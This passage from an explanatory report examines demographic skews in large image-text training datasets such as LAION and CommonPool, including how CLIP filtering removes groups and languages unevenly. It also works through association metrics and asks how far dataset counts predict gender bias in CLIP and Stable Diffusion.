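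Girrbach and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison between datasets because they ran the same detector and classifiers on LAION-400M and Conceptual 12M. In Conceptual 12M, they labelled 12.4 million people in 4.2 million images and found a composition close to that of LAION-400M, with somewhat more White people. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), the creators of Conceptual 12M had earlier compared how often demographic words appeared in the captions and found no large differences. But captions seldom mention race, so the people pictured can be very unbalanced even when these words appear about equally often.

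### Younger women and older men

Both classifiers used on LAION-5B put most faces at ages 20 to 39, though FairFace puts more of them in their twenties and DeepFace more in their thirties. Older people are scarce in earlier collections too. Dulhanty and Wong audited ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled photographs, and found that people over 60 made up 1.71% of the faces (cited by Girrbach and colleagues).

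Age and gender also interact. To measure this, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used Ducher's Z, which compares how often two attributes occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose that a share p of the faces are women, a share q are in their twenties, and a share r are both. If r is larger than pq, the share expected by chance, then

Z = (r − pq) / (min(p, q) − pq)

The denominator is the largest possible excess, so Z is 1 when the smaller group lies entirely inside the larger one. Z is 0 when there is no association. If r is smaller than pq, a similar formula gives a negative value, down to −1.

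For women aged 20 to 29, Z was 0.35. In a hypothetical dataset with 40% women and 30% people in their twenties, chance alone would make 12% of the faces women in their twenties, and the maximum possible share would be 30%. A Z of 0.35 would put the share at 0.12 + 0.35 × (0.30 − 0.12) = 0.183, or 18.3%. Women would then make up 61% of the people in their twenties, compared with 40% of the whole dataset.

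FairFace finds more women than expected below the age of 30 and more men than expected above it. DeepFace finds the same pattern with the switch at 40, which fits its tendency to estimate higher ages. Age classifiers could produce this pattern if they estimated lower ages for women than for men of the same age. Amazon's Rekognition offers some reassurance because it shows a similar pattern in CommonPool, where women outnumber men among the youngest faces and men outnumber women above about 20. But all three tools could share the error, and none of these studies checked for it using people's real ages.

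The findings on race and gender are weaker. Both classifiers detect fewer Middle Eastern women in LAION-5B than expected (Z = −0.32 with FairFace). DeepFace also detects fewer Black women than expected, but FairFace detects slightly more. The classifiers also give different results on whether Asian or Middle Eastern people are better represented. In both sets of results, Black, Indian and Latino people each make up less than an equal share, and older Black people are especially rare.

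The faces in the multilingual half of LAION-5B are demographically similar to those in the English half. They are slightly older and slightly more diverse by race, but also more male. Adding captions in other languages therefore did little to balance the faces overall, and it made the gender balance worse.

### Where the pictures come from

Language makes a much bigger difference to geography. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took captions that mention one of 20 common objects, such as a house, a road or a flag. A language model picked out place names, looked them up in a geographical database and chose the most likely country. On 5,000 captions the researchers labelled by hand, 91% of the countries it assigned were right, and it identified 93% of those it should have. A separate classifier then discarded images that did not show the object.

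Across the English captions of Re-LAION (the cleaned LAION-5B), DataComp-1B and Conceptual 12M, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the images with a known country. Africa accounted for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America had 26.4%, but Europe still had the largest share, at 40.9%. This may partly explain why the multilingual faces are not more diverse.

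A country's share of Re-LAION's English captions correlates strongly with the size of its economy (0.84) but only weakly with its population (0.26). For eight of the objects, Basu and colleagues also compared each country's share of images with its share in real-world statistics, such as the number of houses. On average, about a third of countries had less than two-thirds of their real-world share, and another third had more than one and a half times it. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

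These shares cover only captions that name a place, and 55 to 58% of the English captions name none. For living rooms, the figure is about 85%. Locations are probably not missing at random, since people tend to mention a place when it is unfamiliar to their readers. An American website may caption a kitchen in Ohio as just "kitchen". If so, the true US share is even higher than the measured one.

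A simpler method gives a different ranking. Girrbach and colleagues searched LAION-400M's captions for the names of countries and found China first with 1.78 million images, followed by France, the United States and India. The United Kingdom came eleventh. This search misses captions that mention "Texas" or "London" without naming the country, which Basu and colleagues' method would assign to one, so it probably undercounts the places that English-language websites mention most. But it does cover people. The United States and India each have about 600,000 images with at least one visible person. China drops to fourth by this measure, because fewer than a quarter of the images that mention it show anyone.

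A dataset can contain more pictures of one country than another but less variety among them, which counting images alone would not reveal. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but most of the pictures of Norway show mountains, bridges and other scenery, while those of Mexico cover a wider range of subjects, including police and migrants.

### What the CLIP filter removes

All the LAION figures describe data that had already passed a CLIP filter. To find out what such a filter does, Hong and colleagues applied one to a random subset of 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool. They scored every pair with a large version of CLIP and kept those scoring at least 0.243, the cut-off that leaves the top 30%, or 3.84 million pairs. They then calculated each group's pass rate, the percentage of its pairs that the filter keeps.

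First they searched the captions for words that describe identity. Captions with "woman" or "women" had a pass rate of 61%, about twice the average, which is to be expected because a caption that mentions a person is more likely to describe the picture than a file name or a product code is. It is therefore more useful to compare identity words with each other. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" had much lower pass rates than those with words for other groups. Dodge and colleagues had found the same pattern in text datasets, but the filter in that case used a list of banned words, many of them sexual, and CLIP has no such list.

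There are at least two possible explanations. A photograph seldom shows a person's sexual orientation, so the image may contain little that CLIP can match to the word. Or CLIP's own training data may have included too few captions with these words for it to learn them well. Pass rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Either way, filtering leaves fewer examples of these words for a model to learn from.

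Pass rates also varied with combinations of words. Captions with an Asian or Latino identity word passed the filter more often when they also mentioned women than when they mentioned men, and the reverse was true for "European". Among ordinary words, "queen" and "valentines" passed more often alongside words for women, and "technology" and "career" alongside words for men. Hong and colleagues read this as a preference for stereotypical pairs. The evidence is suggestive at best, because some of the identity combinations had only slightly more than ten captions, and the ordinary words were those with the largest gaps in a long list, where chance alone would produce some large gaps.

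### Exclusion amplification

Filtering can also widen an existing gap by removing a larger share of data from an already under-represented group than from better-represented groups. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification. Their main example uses the 11,000 images in which Rekognition found exactly one face. Images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards.

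The pass rates follow from these two numbers and the difference between the rates, which was 3.8 percentage points. For every 100 images of women there were 142.1 of men before filtering and 163.9 after it. The men's pass rate must therefore be 163.9 / 142.1 ≈ 1.153 times the women's. If the women's rate is w, then

1.153w − w = 0.038, so w ≈ 0.248

The filter kept about 24.8% of the images of women and 28.6% of the images of men. Out of 1,000 women and 1,421 men, about 248 women and 406 men remain.

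The increase from 42.1% to 63.9% corresponds to a smaller change in the dataset as a whole, where women's share of the images falls by 3.4 points, from 41.3% to 37.9%. That drop is real, but it is smaller than the difference between FairFace's and DeepFace's estimates of the proportion of men in LAION-5B.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 3.8-point gap. With about 6,500 images of men and 4,500 of women, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.7 points. Hong and colleagues also repeated the analysis with gender labels from CLIP itself. The filter kept 608 of 2,444 images of women (24.9%) and 847 of 3,070 images of men (27.6%). This 2.7-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so its confidence interval barely excludes zero. The repeat analysis also does not independently confirm the first, because the faces came from the same images.

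The pattern is clearer for age. Women were both more numerous than men and more likely to pass the filter among young people, while the reverse was true among older people. CLIP-filtering thus strengthens the skew towards younger women and older men that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found in LAION-5B, and may have helped create it there.

Race does not follow the pattern. Black faces had the highest pass rate (35% for men and 29% for women), followed by Latino, White and Asian faces. Exclusion amplification would predict the highest rate for White faces, which made up 66.8% of the total before filtering. The race labels also came from CLIP, which was least accurate for Latino women, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that the filter favours whichever group is already in the majority.

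### English and the Western web

The largest differences in the audit are between languages. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed the filter. English pairs that pass therefore make up 0.355 × 0.48 ≈ 17% of the original data. The filter keeps 30% of all pairs, so the English share rises from 35.5% to about 57% after filtering, although nobody set a rule about language. Captions in other languages pass only about 20% of the time.

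OpenAI trained CLIP mainly on English text, so CLIP is worse at judging whether a caption fits its picture when the caption is in Hindi than when it is in English. For this reason, *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) describes CLIP-filtering as partly a hidden English filter, and it cites evidence that English dominates more at higher scores. Among the other languages, Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the highest pass rates. Rarer languages generally had lower pass rates, so exclusion amplification does hold here.

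Hong and colleagues found a similar divide between websites. Using all 12.8 million pairs, they compared country domains, the endings of web addresses such as .de for Germany. Most of the domains with the highest pass rates belonged to Western countries, and most of those with the lowest did not. Grouping sites by server location gave the same result, although a server may be in a different country from the people who run the site. Among English captions alone, the gap narrowed and some non-Western countries had high pass rates, so language explains a good part of the divide but not all of it.

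### Is the filter biased, or are the captions worse?

Hong and colleagues do not show that CLIP would reject a picture because of the person in it. Some websites have better captions than others, and groups may differ in which websites they appear on. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 points above the next. Customers find stock photos by keyword search, so sellers have good reason to describe them accurately. If more of the older men than the older women in CommonPool came from such sites, even a filter that measured caption accuracy perfectly would keep more of the men.

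A direct test would change only the person's apparent gender or race in an image, keep the caption and background the same, and compare the CLIP scores. Hong and colleagues leave this kind of test to future work. The women are missing from the training data whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it. A better filter would help if CLIP is at fault, but if the captions really are worse, the solution is to rewrite them.

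The face results are also limited to images with a single face, and software estimated the labels. Only the comparisons of domains and caption words used millions of pairs.

### Other filters, and what might work better

A different filter does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs at Google and made three training sets of 5 billion each. They selected the first with CLIP and the second with a classifier they had trained on multilingual web data. The third was a random sample of English pairs. Models trained on CLIP's selection did best on standard tests, which mostly use Western images. On tests with household objects and landmarks from around the world, models trained on either filtered set did worse than those trained on the random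 sample. The random sample was in English, so the loss of other languages cannot fully explain the result.

This experiment measured model performance and did not count the people each filter removed. Outsiders cannot count them either, because Google has not released the data. But some of the discarded pairs evidently helped models recognise a stove or a toothbrush in a poor household, which counters a possible defence of filtering, that it removes only worthless pairs.

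Wang and colleagues also tried to correct the balance of languages. Even without a quality filter, English made up 35.4% of their data, almost the same as in unfiltered CommonPool, while Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together made up 0.8%. They raised each of these seven to 1% by repeating its pairs during training. The models improved on those languages and on the tests of cultural diversity, and became slightly worse on common languages. But repeating pictures adds no new people to the data, and because Maori started at 0.001%, each of its pairs had to appear about a thousand times as often as before.

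Another option is to filter each group separately, which *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) suggests as a way to preserve diversity. If a developer kept the top 30% of the pairs in every language, English would stay at 35.5% of CommonPool instead of rising to 57%. This is easy for languages, which software can identify from the caption. It is much harder for gender or race, because the developer would first have to label everyone, which leads to errors and objections. Filtering separately would also leave the original gap in place.

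The same paper proposes a method in which a model repeatedly selects the data for its own further training. According to the paper, such a model tends to choose examples that confirm what it has already learned, so the method mixes in other data to counter this. In Hong and colleagues' data, for example, if a second round of filtering favoured images of men by the same factor of 1.153, men would outnumber women by 89% instead of 63.9%.

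Steps other than CLIP-filtering can also remove people unevenly. Hong and colleagues' audit does not cover the people in the pairs that the DataComp team had already deleted as unsafe. Research on text gives some reason for concern about that step. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters that developers use to remove harmful content. The filters reduced harmful content but made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less represented, probably because such filters cannot easily distinguish an insult from an ordinary mention of the people it targets.

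If a developer has a model write new captions before filtering, pictures from sites with poor alt-text could pass more often, and Hong and colleagues' pass rates would no longer apply. The new captions also describe people in a different tone. When Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe each person in LAION-400M, the descriptions were positive overall and seldom included words related to crime. But many developers write new captions only for images that have already passed a filter. Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image, for example, drew on LAION-2B, so new captions could not restore the pictures that CLIP had removed years before.

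## In what roles and contexts are different groups shown?

Auditors have several formulas for measuring stereotyped associations between a group and a word, an activity or a facial expression. The same association can look large by one formula and negligible by another.

### Three measures on one table

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 captioned images, and 50 of the captions contain a crime word.

| | Crime word | No crime word | Total |
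|---|---|---|---|
| Images of women | 10 | 390 | 400 |
| Images of men | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 images, 40% show women, 5% have a crime word, and 1% show women and have a crime word. If gender and crime words were unrelated, that last share would be 2% (40% × 5%), or 20 images instead of 10.

The relative change in share compares a group's share of the crime captions with its share of everything:

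Δ = (r/q)/p − 1

Women are 20% of the people with crime captions and 40% of people overall, so Δ = 0.2/0.4 − 1 = −0.5. For men, Δ = 0.8/0.6 − 1 = +0.33.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Church and Hanks introduced in 1990 to measure how closely two words are related, is the logarithm of the observed share divided by the expected one:

PMI = ln(r/(pq))

This gives ln(0.01/0.02) = −0.69 for women and ln(0.04/0.03) = +0.29 for men.

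Ducher's Z, used earlier in the figures on age and gender, is the difference between r and pq divided by the largest difference possible given the totals. Men have more crime captions than expected, so their Z is (0.04 − 0.03)/(0.05 − 0.03) = +0.5. When a group has fewer than expected, the denominator is pq minus the smallest possible overlap, max(0, p + q − 1). For women this overlap is zero, so Z = (0.01 − 0.02)/0.02 = −0.5.

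| | Women | Men | Possible range for women | Possible range for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change | −0.5 | +0.33 | −1 to +1.5 | −1 to +0.67 |
| PMI | −0.69 | +0.29 | −∞ to +0.92 | −∞ to +0.51 |
| Ducher's Z | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 to +1 | −1 to +1 |

PMI equals ln(1 + Δ), so it always ranks groups in the same order as the relative change, Δ. Doubling and halving give equal and opposite PMI values (+0.69 and −0.69), but the relative change is easier to explain. Both measures can reach much higher values for small groups than for large ones. Men's share starts at 60% and can rise by at most 67%, while a share that starts at 2% could rise by 4,900%. Z has no such limit, and when there are only two groups, their Z values are always the same size with opposite signs.

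Z has the opposite weakness, since it barely changes when a small minority's share does. If a group is 3% of the people and 9% of those with crime captions, its relative change is +200% but its Z is only (0.09 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.06. The men in the table have a far smaller relative change but a Z eight times as high. Relative change is therefore the better measure of how differently a minority is portrayed.

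All three measures become unstable when a group is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 images show a group, chance predicts 0.5 crime captions for it. With no crime captions, the group gets a relative change of −100%, a PMI of minus infinity and a Z of −1. With one, the values become +100%, +0.69 and +0.05, and the classifier could have put the person in that image in the wrong group. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues therefore leave out groups that make up less than 1% of the faces in their LAION-5B sample.

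Rare words cause the same problem as rare groups. In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) used several measures to rank thousands of image labels by how much more strongly each was associated with "man" than with "woman". Two of the measures, a variant of PMI and one based on overlap, shared only 7 of their top 100 labels, because some formulas favour common labels and others favour rare ones. A published list of a dataset's "most gendered" words therefore depends partly on the formula. Aka and colleagues recommend dividing PMI by −ln r, which keeps it between −1 and 1. In the example, this gives −0.15 for women and +0.09 for men.

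*Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) describes five other measures, which summarise a whole table in one number. A widely used one, Cramér's V, runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.09 here, which the conventional thresholds class as a weak association. The value is low despite the halving for women because 95% of the images have no crime word.

### Activities and facial expressions

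Human labels give the clearest evidence on activities. In the labels that Garcia and colleagues collected for Conceptual Captions, 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men were posing, while 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men were doing sport. The measures below are calculated from those percentages and the overall shares of men and women.

| | Relative change, women | Relative change, men | Ducher's Z |
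|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | −73% | +40% | 0.73 (with men) |
| Posing | +49% | −27% | 0.27 (with women) |

Sport is much more strongly associated with men than posing is with women, although the gap in raw percentages is about 22 points in both cases. The workers agreed fairly well about activities, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65.

The workers agreed less about emotions (0.37), and all three chose the same emotion for fewer than half of the people. They more often labelled women as happy and men as neutral. Sadness, fear and anger together made up only 2.33% of the labels, too few to say much about any of them.

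Dominguez-Catena and colleagues studied more faces, from LAION-5B, but used the software Emo-AffectNet to classify their expressions. Anger was associated with men (Z = 0.42) and happiness with women (Z = 0.19). If men are 60% of the faces, a Z of 0.42 means that they are about 77% of the angry ones. The results were stable across 1,000 random resamples of the faces, with 95% intervals of 0.40 to 0.43 for anger and 0.18 to 0.20 for happiness. Associations between emotion and race were weak and depended on which tool had supplied the race labels.

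The narrow intervals rule out chance in sampling, but the classifier itself may be more likely to label male faces angry. It gets only 66.4% of expressions right on its own test set, so its errors could easily differ between men and women. Suppose that 3% of men and 3% of women really look angry, and that the classifier recognises 65% of them. Suppose also that it wrongly labels 4% of the other men angry, but only 1% of the other women. If 60% of the people pictured were men, the measured Z would be about 0.37, close to the published figure, even though men and women looked angry equally often.

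The human labels don't resolve this question, because people hold the same stereotype, a well-documented one that psychologists call "angry man, happy woman". A better check would compare the classifier's errors on photographs of men and women who were asked to make the same expressions. Until someone does this for Emo-AffectNet, the result for anger could come from the dataset, the classifier or both.

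### Crime words in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues searched the alt-text of LAION-400M for 63 crime-related words, including "arson", "bribery", "terrorist" and "thug". They dropped matching images with unclear or mixed labels, then calculated each group's relative change in share.

| Group | Change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
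| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The +206% for Middle Eastern people means that their share of the crime-word images is about three times their share of the dataset. White people are probably still the largest group in those images, because they are more than 56% of everyone with a race label, and a 22% drop from 56% leaves about 44%. The +57% for men is much smaller than +206%, but it is close to the maximum possible for them. If men are 55% of the people labelled as men or women, a 57% increase takes them to about 86%, and their Z would be 0.68.

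A caption that contains a crime word does not always describe the person in the picture as a criminal. "Homicide" may appear with a photograph of a detective or a grieving relative, "arrest" with a police officer, and "gangster" with an actor. Girrbach and colleagues removed words that did not clearly point to crime, such as "insane", but kept "battery" and "warrant", which also have meanings unrelated to crime.

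These few ambiguous words probably don't explain the result for gender, because all but one ("felony") of the 59 crime words that appear at least 100 times in the captions lean towards men. The result for race is less certain. The race classifier's input includes clothing as well as faces, and if it identifies Middle Eastern people partly by headscarves or uniforms, it may be more likely to pick out pictures from news about conflict. Someone could check for both problems by reading a few hundred of the captions and recording whether each person is a suspect, a victim, an official, an actor or something else.

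A vision-language model's descriptions of each person provide a partial check, because they were based on the image, not the alt-text. Crime words appear in only 0.1 to 0.3% of these descriptions, but they are nearly three times as common for men as for women and twice as common for Middle Eastern as for White people. In the alt-text, they are almost four times as common for Middle Eastern as for White people (3.06/0.78 ≈ 3.9). Some of the association therefore seems to be visible in the images, although Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate what the images show from what the model added.

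The tone of the captions also differs between groups. Girrbach and colleagues scored the alt-text with VADER, a rule-based program that rates text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and excluded captions that scored exactly zero. Of the remaining captions, 33% were negative for men and 21% for women, and the average scores were 0.06 for men and 0.12 for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions (40%) and the lowest average score (0.03), while White and Southeast Asian people had the highest averages, at about 0.11. A trained classifier confirmed the difference between men and women. But a negative caption is not necessarily hostile to the person shown, since even a sympathetic report about a bombing can contain many negative words.

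### Themes for fourteen groups

Searching for crime words can only reveal associations with crime, so Girrbach and colleagues looked for themes not listed in advance. They analysed their roughly 200 million generated descriptions for 14 intersectional groups (two genders in each of seven racial or ethnic categories).

They first used a language model to turn each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The individual numbers don't stand for anything recognisable, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each embedding from a small number of features in a large learned dictionary. The dictionary has 16 to 64 times as many features as the embedding has numbers, but the network can use only about 20 or 32 of them for each description. This limit makes each feature more likely to stand for one recurring subject, such as cricket.

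To name the features, the researchers compared each one with 2,392 topic names taken from a Google list and a news-industry list, and kept the five closest. They then counted how often each feature was active in the descriptions of each group. If a feature close to "cricket" is active mostly for South Asian men, that pair gets a high PMI. In symbols, the joint probability of a group i and a topic t is a sum over all the features F:

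P(i, t) = Σ P(i | F) P(t | F) P(F)

The formula assumes that, once the feature is known, the topic gives no further information about the group. The researchers averaged the results over 24 autoencoders with different settings, because results can vary from run to run. They also added up each topic's scores over 20 ways of grouping similar topics, so the final scores rank the topics but cannot be converted into percentages. The table lists some of each group's top 20 topics.

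| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, American football, assault | curriculum, poverty and hunger, skin conditions |
| East Asian | anime, martial arts, video games | anime, Chinese medicine, school |
| Latino | bullfighting, Lamborghini, soccer | off-road motorcycling, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, firearms, military service | Islam, freedom of religion, archaeology |
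| South Asian | kabaddi (a contact sport), cricket, Hinduism | Hinduism, kabaddi, folk music |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour market | culture, fruit and vegetables, natural medicine |
| White | men's health, ice hockey, ageing | beauty pageants, contraception, flowers |

Some matches are mistakes. "Java (programming language)" scores highly for Southeast Asian people because of the island of Java. "Curling", a top topic for Black women, probably comes from descriptions of curly hair, not the sport. Girrbach and colleagues cannot explain why "volcanic eruption" is matched with the same group. The regional themes also come partly from the method, since the researchers used country names and ethnic terms to find training images for the race classifier.

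White people's themes include pregnancy, weddings and retirement, which could apply to anyone, whereas Middle Eastern men appear with weapons and soldiers. Girrbach and colleagues take the generic themes as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. White people's low PMI scores fit that reading, although the maximum possible PMI is lower for large groups anyway.

Every one of those pictures may be accurate. Wars have taken place in the Middle East, and photographers went there to cover them. Men also commit most violent crime, so a dataset of truthful news captions would associate crime words with men. The distortion comes from what gets photographed and put on English-language websites. If White people appear at weddings as well as in wars, and Middle Eastern people appear mainly in wars, true captions will still give a false impression of ordinary life in the Middle East.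 A model trained on the pairs has no information about why anyone took the photographs. Adding pictures of everyday life would help with this distortion, which would remain even if every false caption were corrected.

### Hateful and sexualised text

Some associations are harmful whether or not they are accurate. In their 2021 audit of LAION-400M, Birhane and colleagues counted how often sexual terms accompanied three ordinary words, including "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin.

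| Word in caption | Captions | With a sexual term | Number of those that LAION tagged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34.1% | 164 of 11,782 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 918 of 10,658 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 273 of 2,761 |

LAION's tag marked fewer than one in ten of these pairs as unsafe. The tag probably missed many unsafe pairs, and the word search probably counted too many. Birhane and colleagues had seen pornographic images in the search results for such words, but their list of seven sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", which have many innocent uses. If the program matched parts of words, "hot" would also have matched every "photo". The count also has no comparison rate for a word such as "German", so nobody can calculate how unusual the rate for "Latina" is.

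Two years later, Birhane and colleagues replaced the word list with pysentimiento, a classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives each caption three probabilities, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. They defined the Hate Content Rate as the percentage of captions for which at least one of the three exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.5:

Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions above the cut-off) / (captions sampled)

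Birhane and colleagues sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. The rate of hateful captions was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, or roughly 1.2 million and 8 million captions across the full datasets. The rate is about 15% higher in the larger dataset, but they report 12% because they cautiously compare the top of the smaller dataset's confidence interval with the bottom of the larger one's. They suggest two possible causes. The larger dataset may draw on worse parts of the web, and its CLIP filter had a lower cut-off (0.28 instead of 0.3). The comparison therefore doesn't show that size alone makes a dataset more hateful.

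The difference between the two datasets is more reliable than either rate alone, because the classifier's errors affect both. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the same audit, lists some captions with their scores. Several are violent pornography, and the classifier rates them above 0.9. But a joke begging a man to burn his trousers gets 0.517 for aggression, and a T-shirt slogan gets 0.559 for targeted speech, so both count towards the rate.

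The 2023 audit also tested whether removing unsafe images removes hateful text. LAION's image classifier scores every picture in LAION-2B from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and LAION recommends a cut-off of 0.5. Birhane and colleagues found that 6.25% of the captions above this cut-off were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of those below it. Filtering therefore removes the images most likely to have hateful captions, but if these make up only about 3% of the dataset, more than half of the hateful captions would remain. Some of the remaining captions describe sexual violence against women but accompany inoffensive photographs, so only a filter that checks the text could catch them.

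Girrbach and colleagues later applied pysentimiento to all of LAION-400M and split the results by the gender of the people shown. All three kinds of speech were more common in captions for images of women. This is partly because the classifier's developers trained it on hate against women and immigrants, and much of what scored highest was pornography. Average sentiment can miss this pattern, since captions for women are more positive on average than captions for men but also contain more hate.

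Words for sexual identities have a similar problem. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) propose that auditors ask who is in a dataset, what else is in it, and how the two are associated. To illustrate, they ran a topic classifier on LAION-400M captions that contained terms for queer identities. Many of the most common topics were sexual acts or pornography. Even "heterosexuality" appeared most often with gay pornography, perhaps because people seldom use the word in ordinary captions.

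Díaz and colleagues estimate that deleting the sexual material could remove nearly half of the captions containing certain identity terms. Captions with these terms already pass CLIP filters less often than captions about other groups, so deletion would make the shortage worse. A developer could add other pictures of queer people to make up for the loss. Díaz and colleagues also suggest keeping the sexual captions and tagging them, so that a model can learn to recognise such content while its developers limit how much of it the model produces.

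## How much of a model's bias can be traced to its training data?

How often men and women appear with each word in LAION-400M predicts much of the variation in gender bias across words, both in CLIP models trained on it and in Stable Diffusion, which was trained on similar data. Experiments provide stronger evidence than these correlations. When researchers at Google DeepMind balanced a dataset by gender and trained a new model on it, the largest gap between men and women for any occupation shrank by only 12 to 28%. The evidence on race is more limited. Bias in CLIP has also so far been a poor predictor of bias in the captioning and question-answering systems built on it.

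### Predicting a model's bias from counts

Girrbach and colleagues took words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two published lists and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M (2,261 from the larger list and 356 from the smaller one). For each word, they found the images whose captions contained it and kept those that showed only men or only women. The data measure is the share of these images that showed women. For "sailor", it would be 0.1 if 100 out of 1,000 such images showed women.

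To measure bias in CLIP, they compared the word with a set F of images of women and a set M of images of men:

d = (mean similarity to F − mean similarity to M) / (standard deviation of the similarities to all the images)

Suppose "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.26 to the images of women and 0.24 to the images of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then d = (0.26 − 0.24)/0.02 = 1, so the images of women are on average one standard deviation more similar to "nurse" than the images of men. A negative d means the word is more similar to the images of men. Dividing by the standard deviation makes words comparable, because a gap of 0.02 matters more for a word whose similarities hardly vary from image to image.

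Stable Diffusion has no such score for a picture, so the researchers counted the men and women in the images it generated. They gave versions 1.1 and 1.4 the prompt "A picture of a" followed by each of 3,710 words, and aimed for 100 usable images per word from each version, or 742,000 in all. An image was usable if it showed exactly one person whom a vision-language model could label as a man or a woman. They measured Stable Diffusion's bias for a word as the share of usable images labelled as showing a woman.

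The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts model bias from the data measure. They reported how well it fits as R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

For CLIP, R² was 0.71 with images of men and women from LAION-400M itself, 0.64 with images from PHASE and 0.57 with faces from the CausalFace collection. The general pattern held across 12 CLIP models. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. The fit was worse for the smaller word list, probably because many of its adjectives also describe things other than people.

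### What an R² of 0.64 means

Girrbach and colleagues' figure of 60 to 70% is an R², the share of the variation between words that the fitted line accounts for, not the share of the bias that the data caused.

R² doesn't measure whether a model is more biased than its data, or whether it favours men in every job. Suppose women appear in 20%, 50% and 80% of the training images for three jobs, and in 0%, 50% and 100% of a model's output. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 1, although the model exaggerates both imbalances. R² would also be 1 if the percentage of women in the model's output were ten points lower than in the data for every job.

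Even with an R² of 0.64, the counts don't accurately predict the model's bias for a single word. The typical error is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 of the spread in bias across words, so predictions from the counts are only 40% closer than guessing the average bias for every word. For some words, the data is skewed towards one gender and the model towards the other.

R² can also be high even if the counted data didn't cause the bias. Many stereotypes appear all over the web, so a model trained on a different collection could show much the same pattern. Stable Diffusion is a mild example. It was trained on LAION-5B and uses OpenAI's CLIP to encode prompts, yet the LAION-400M counts predict its bias about as well as they predict CLIP's. Repeating the regression for a model trained without any LAION data would be a good check. If R² hardly fell, the counts would mostly be measuring stereotypes common to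 the whole web.

Not all of the unexplained 30 to 40% is bias that the model added. Some of it must be measurement error, from wrong gender labels and from estimating a share from only 100 images. Some probably comes from indirect associations, in which a word becomes linked to a gender through other words that often appear near it. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

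These results cover only gender. Girrbach and colleagues tried the same analysis for race, but too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White, and they call the race results inconclusive.

### Does Stable Diffusion exaggerate its training data?

To find out whether a model amplifies a bias, researchers have to compare levels, not just patterns. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar did this for 62 occupations. They generated 500 images for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with 500 LAION images whose captions named the occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, amplification is

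A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

In their example, 25% of the training images for "engineer" show women, but only 10% of the generated images do. Amplification is therefore |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The formula fails when the majority gender switches. A fall from 70% women to 30% would count as no amplification, so the researchers left out occupations where the majority switched.

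Averaged over all occupations and prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 exaggerated the gender imbalance in its training data by 12.57 points. This is puzzling because training a model to imitate its data should not obviously make it exaggerate the imbalance. Seshadri and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the wording of the captions. About 60% of the captions mention a person's gender, whereas the prompts do not, and writers are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mention gender, compared with 30% of those for men. The captions that just say "mechanic", which most resemble the prompt, therefore accompany a more male set of images than mechanic captions as a whole.

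In the "engineer" example, women appear in 40% of the images whose captions mention gender and 10% of the images whose captions don't. The model's figure is also 10%, so it shows no amplification relative to the second group.

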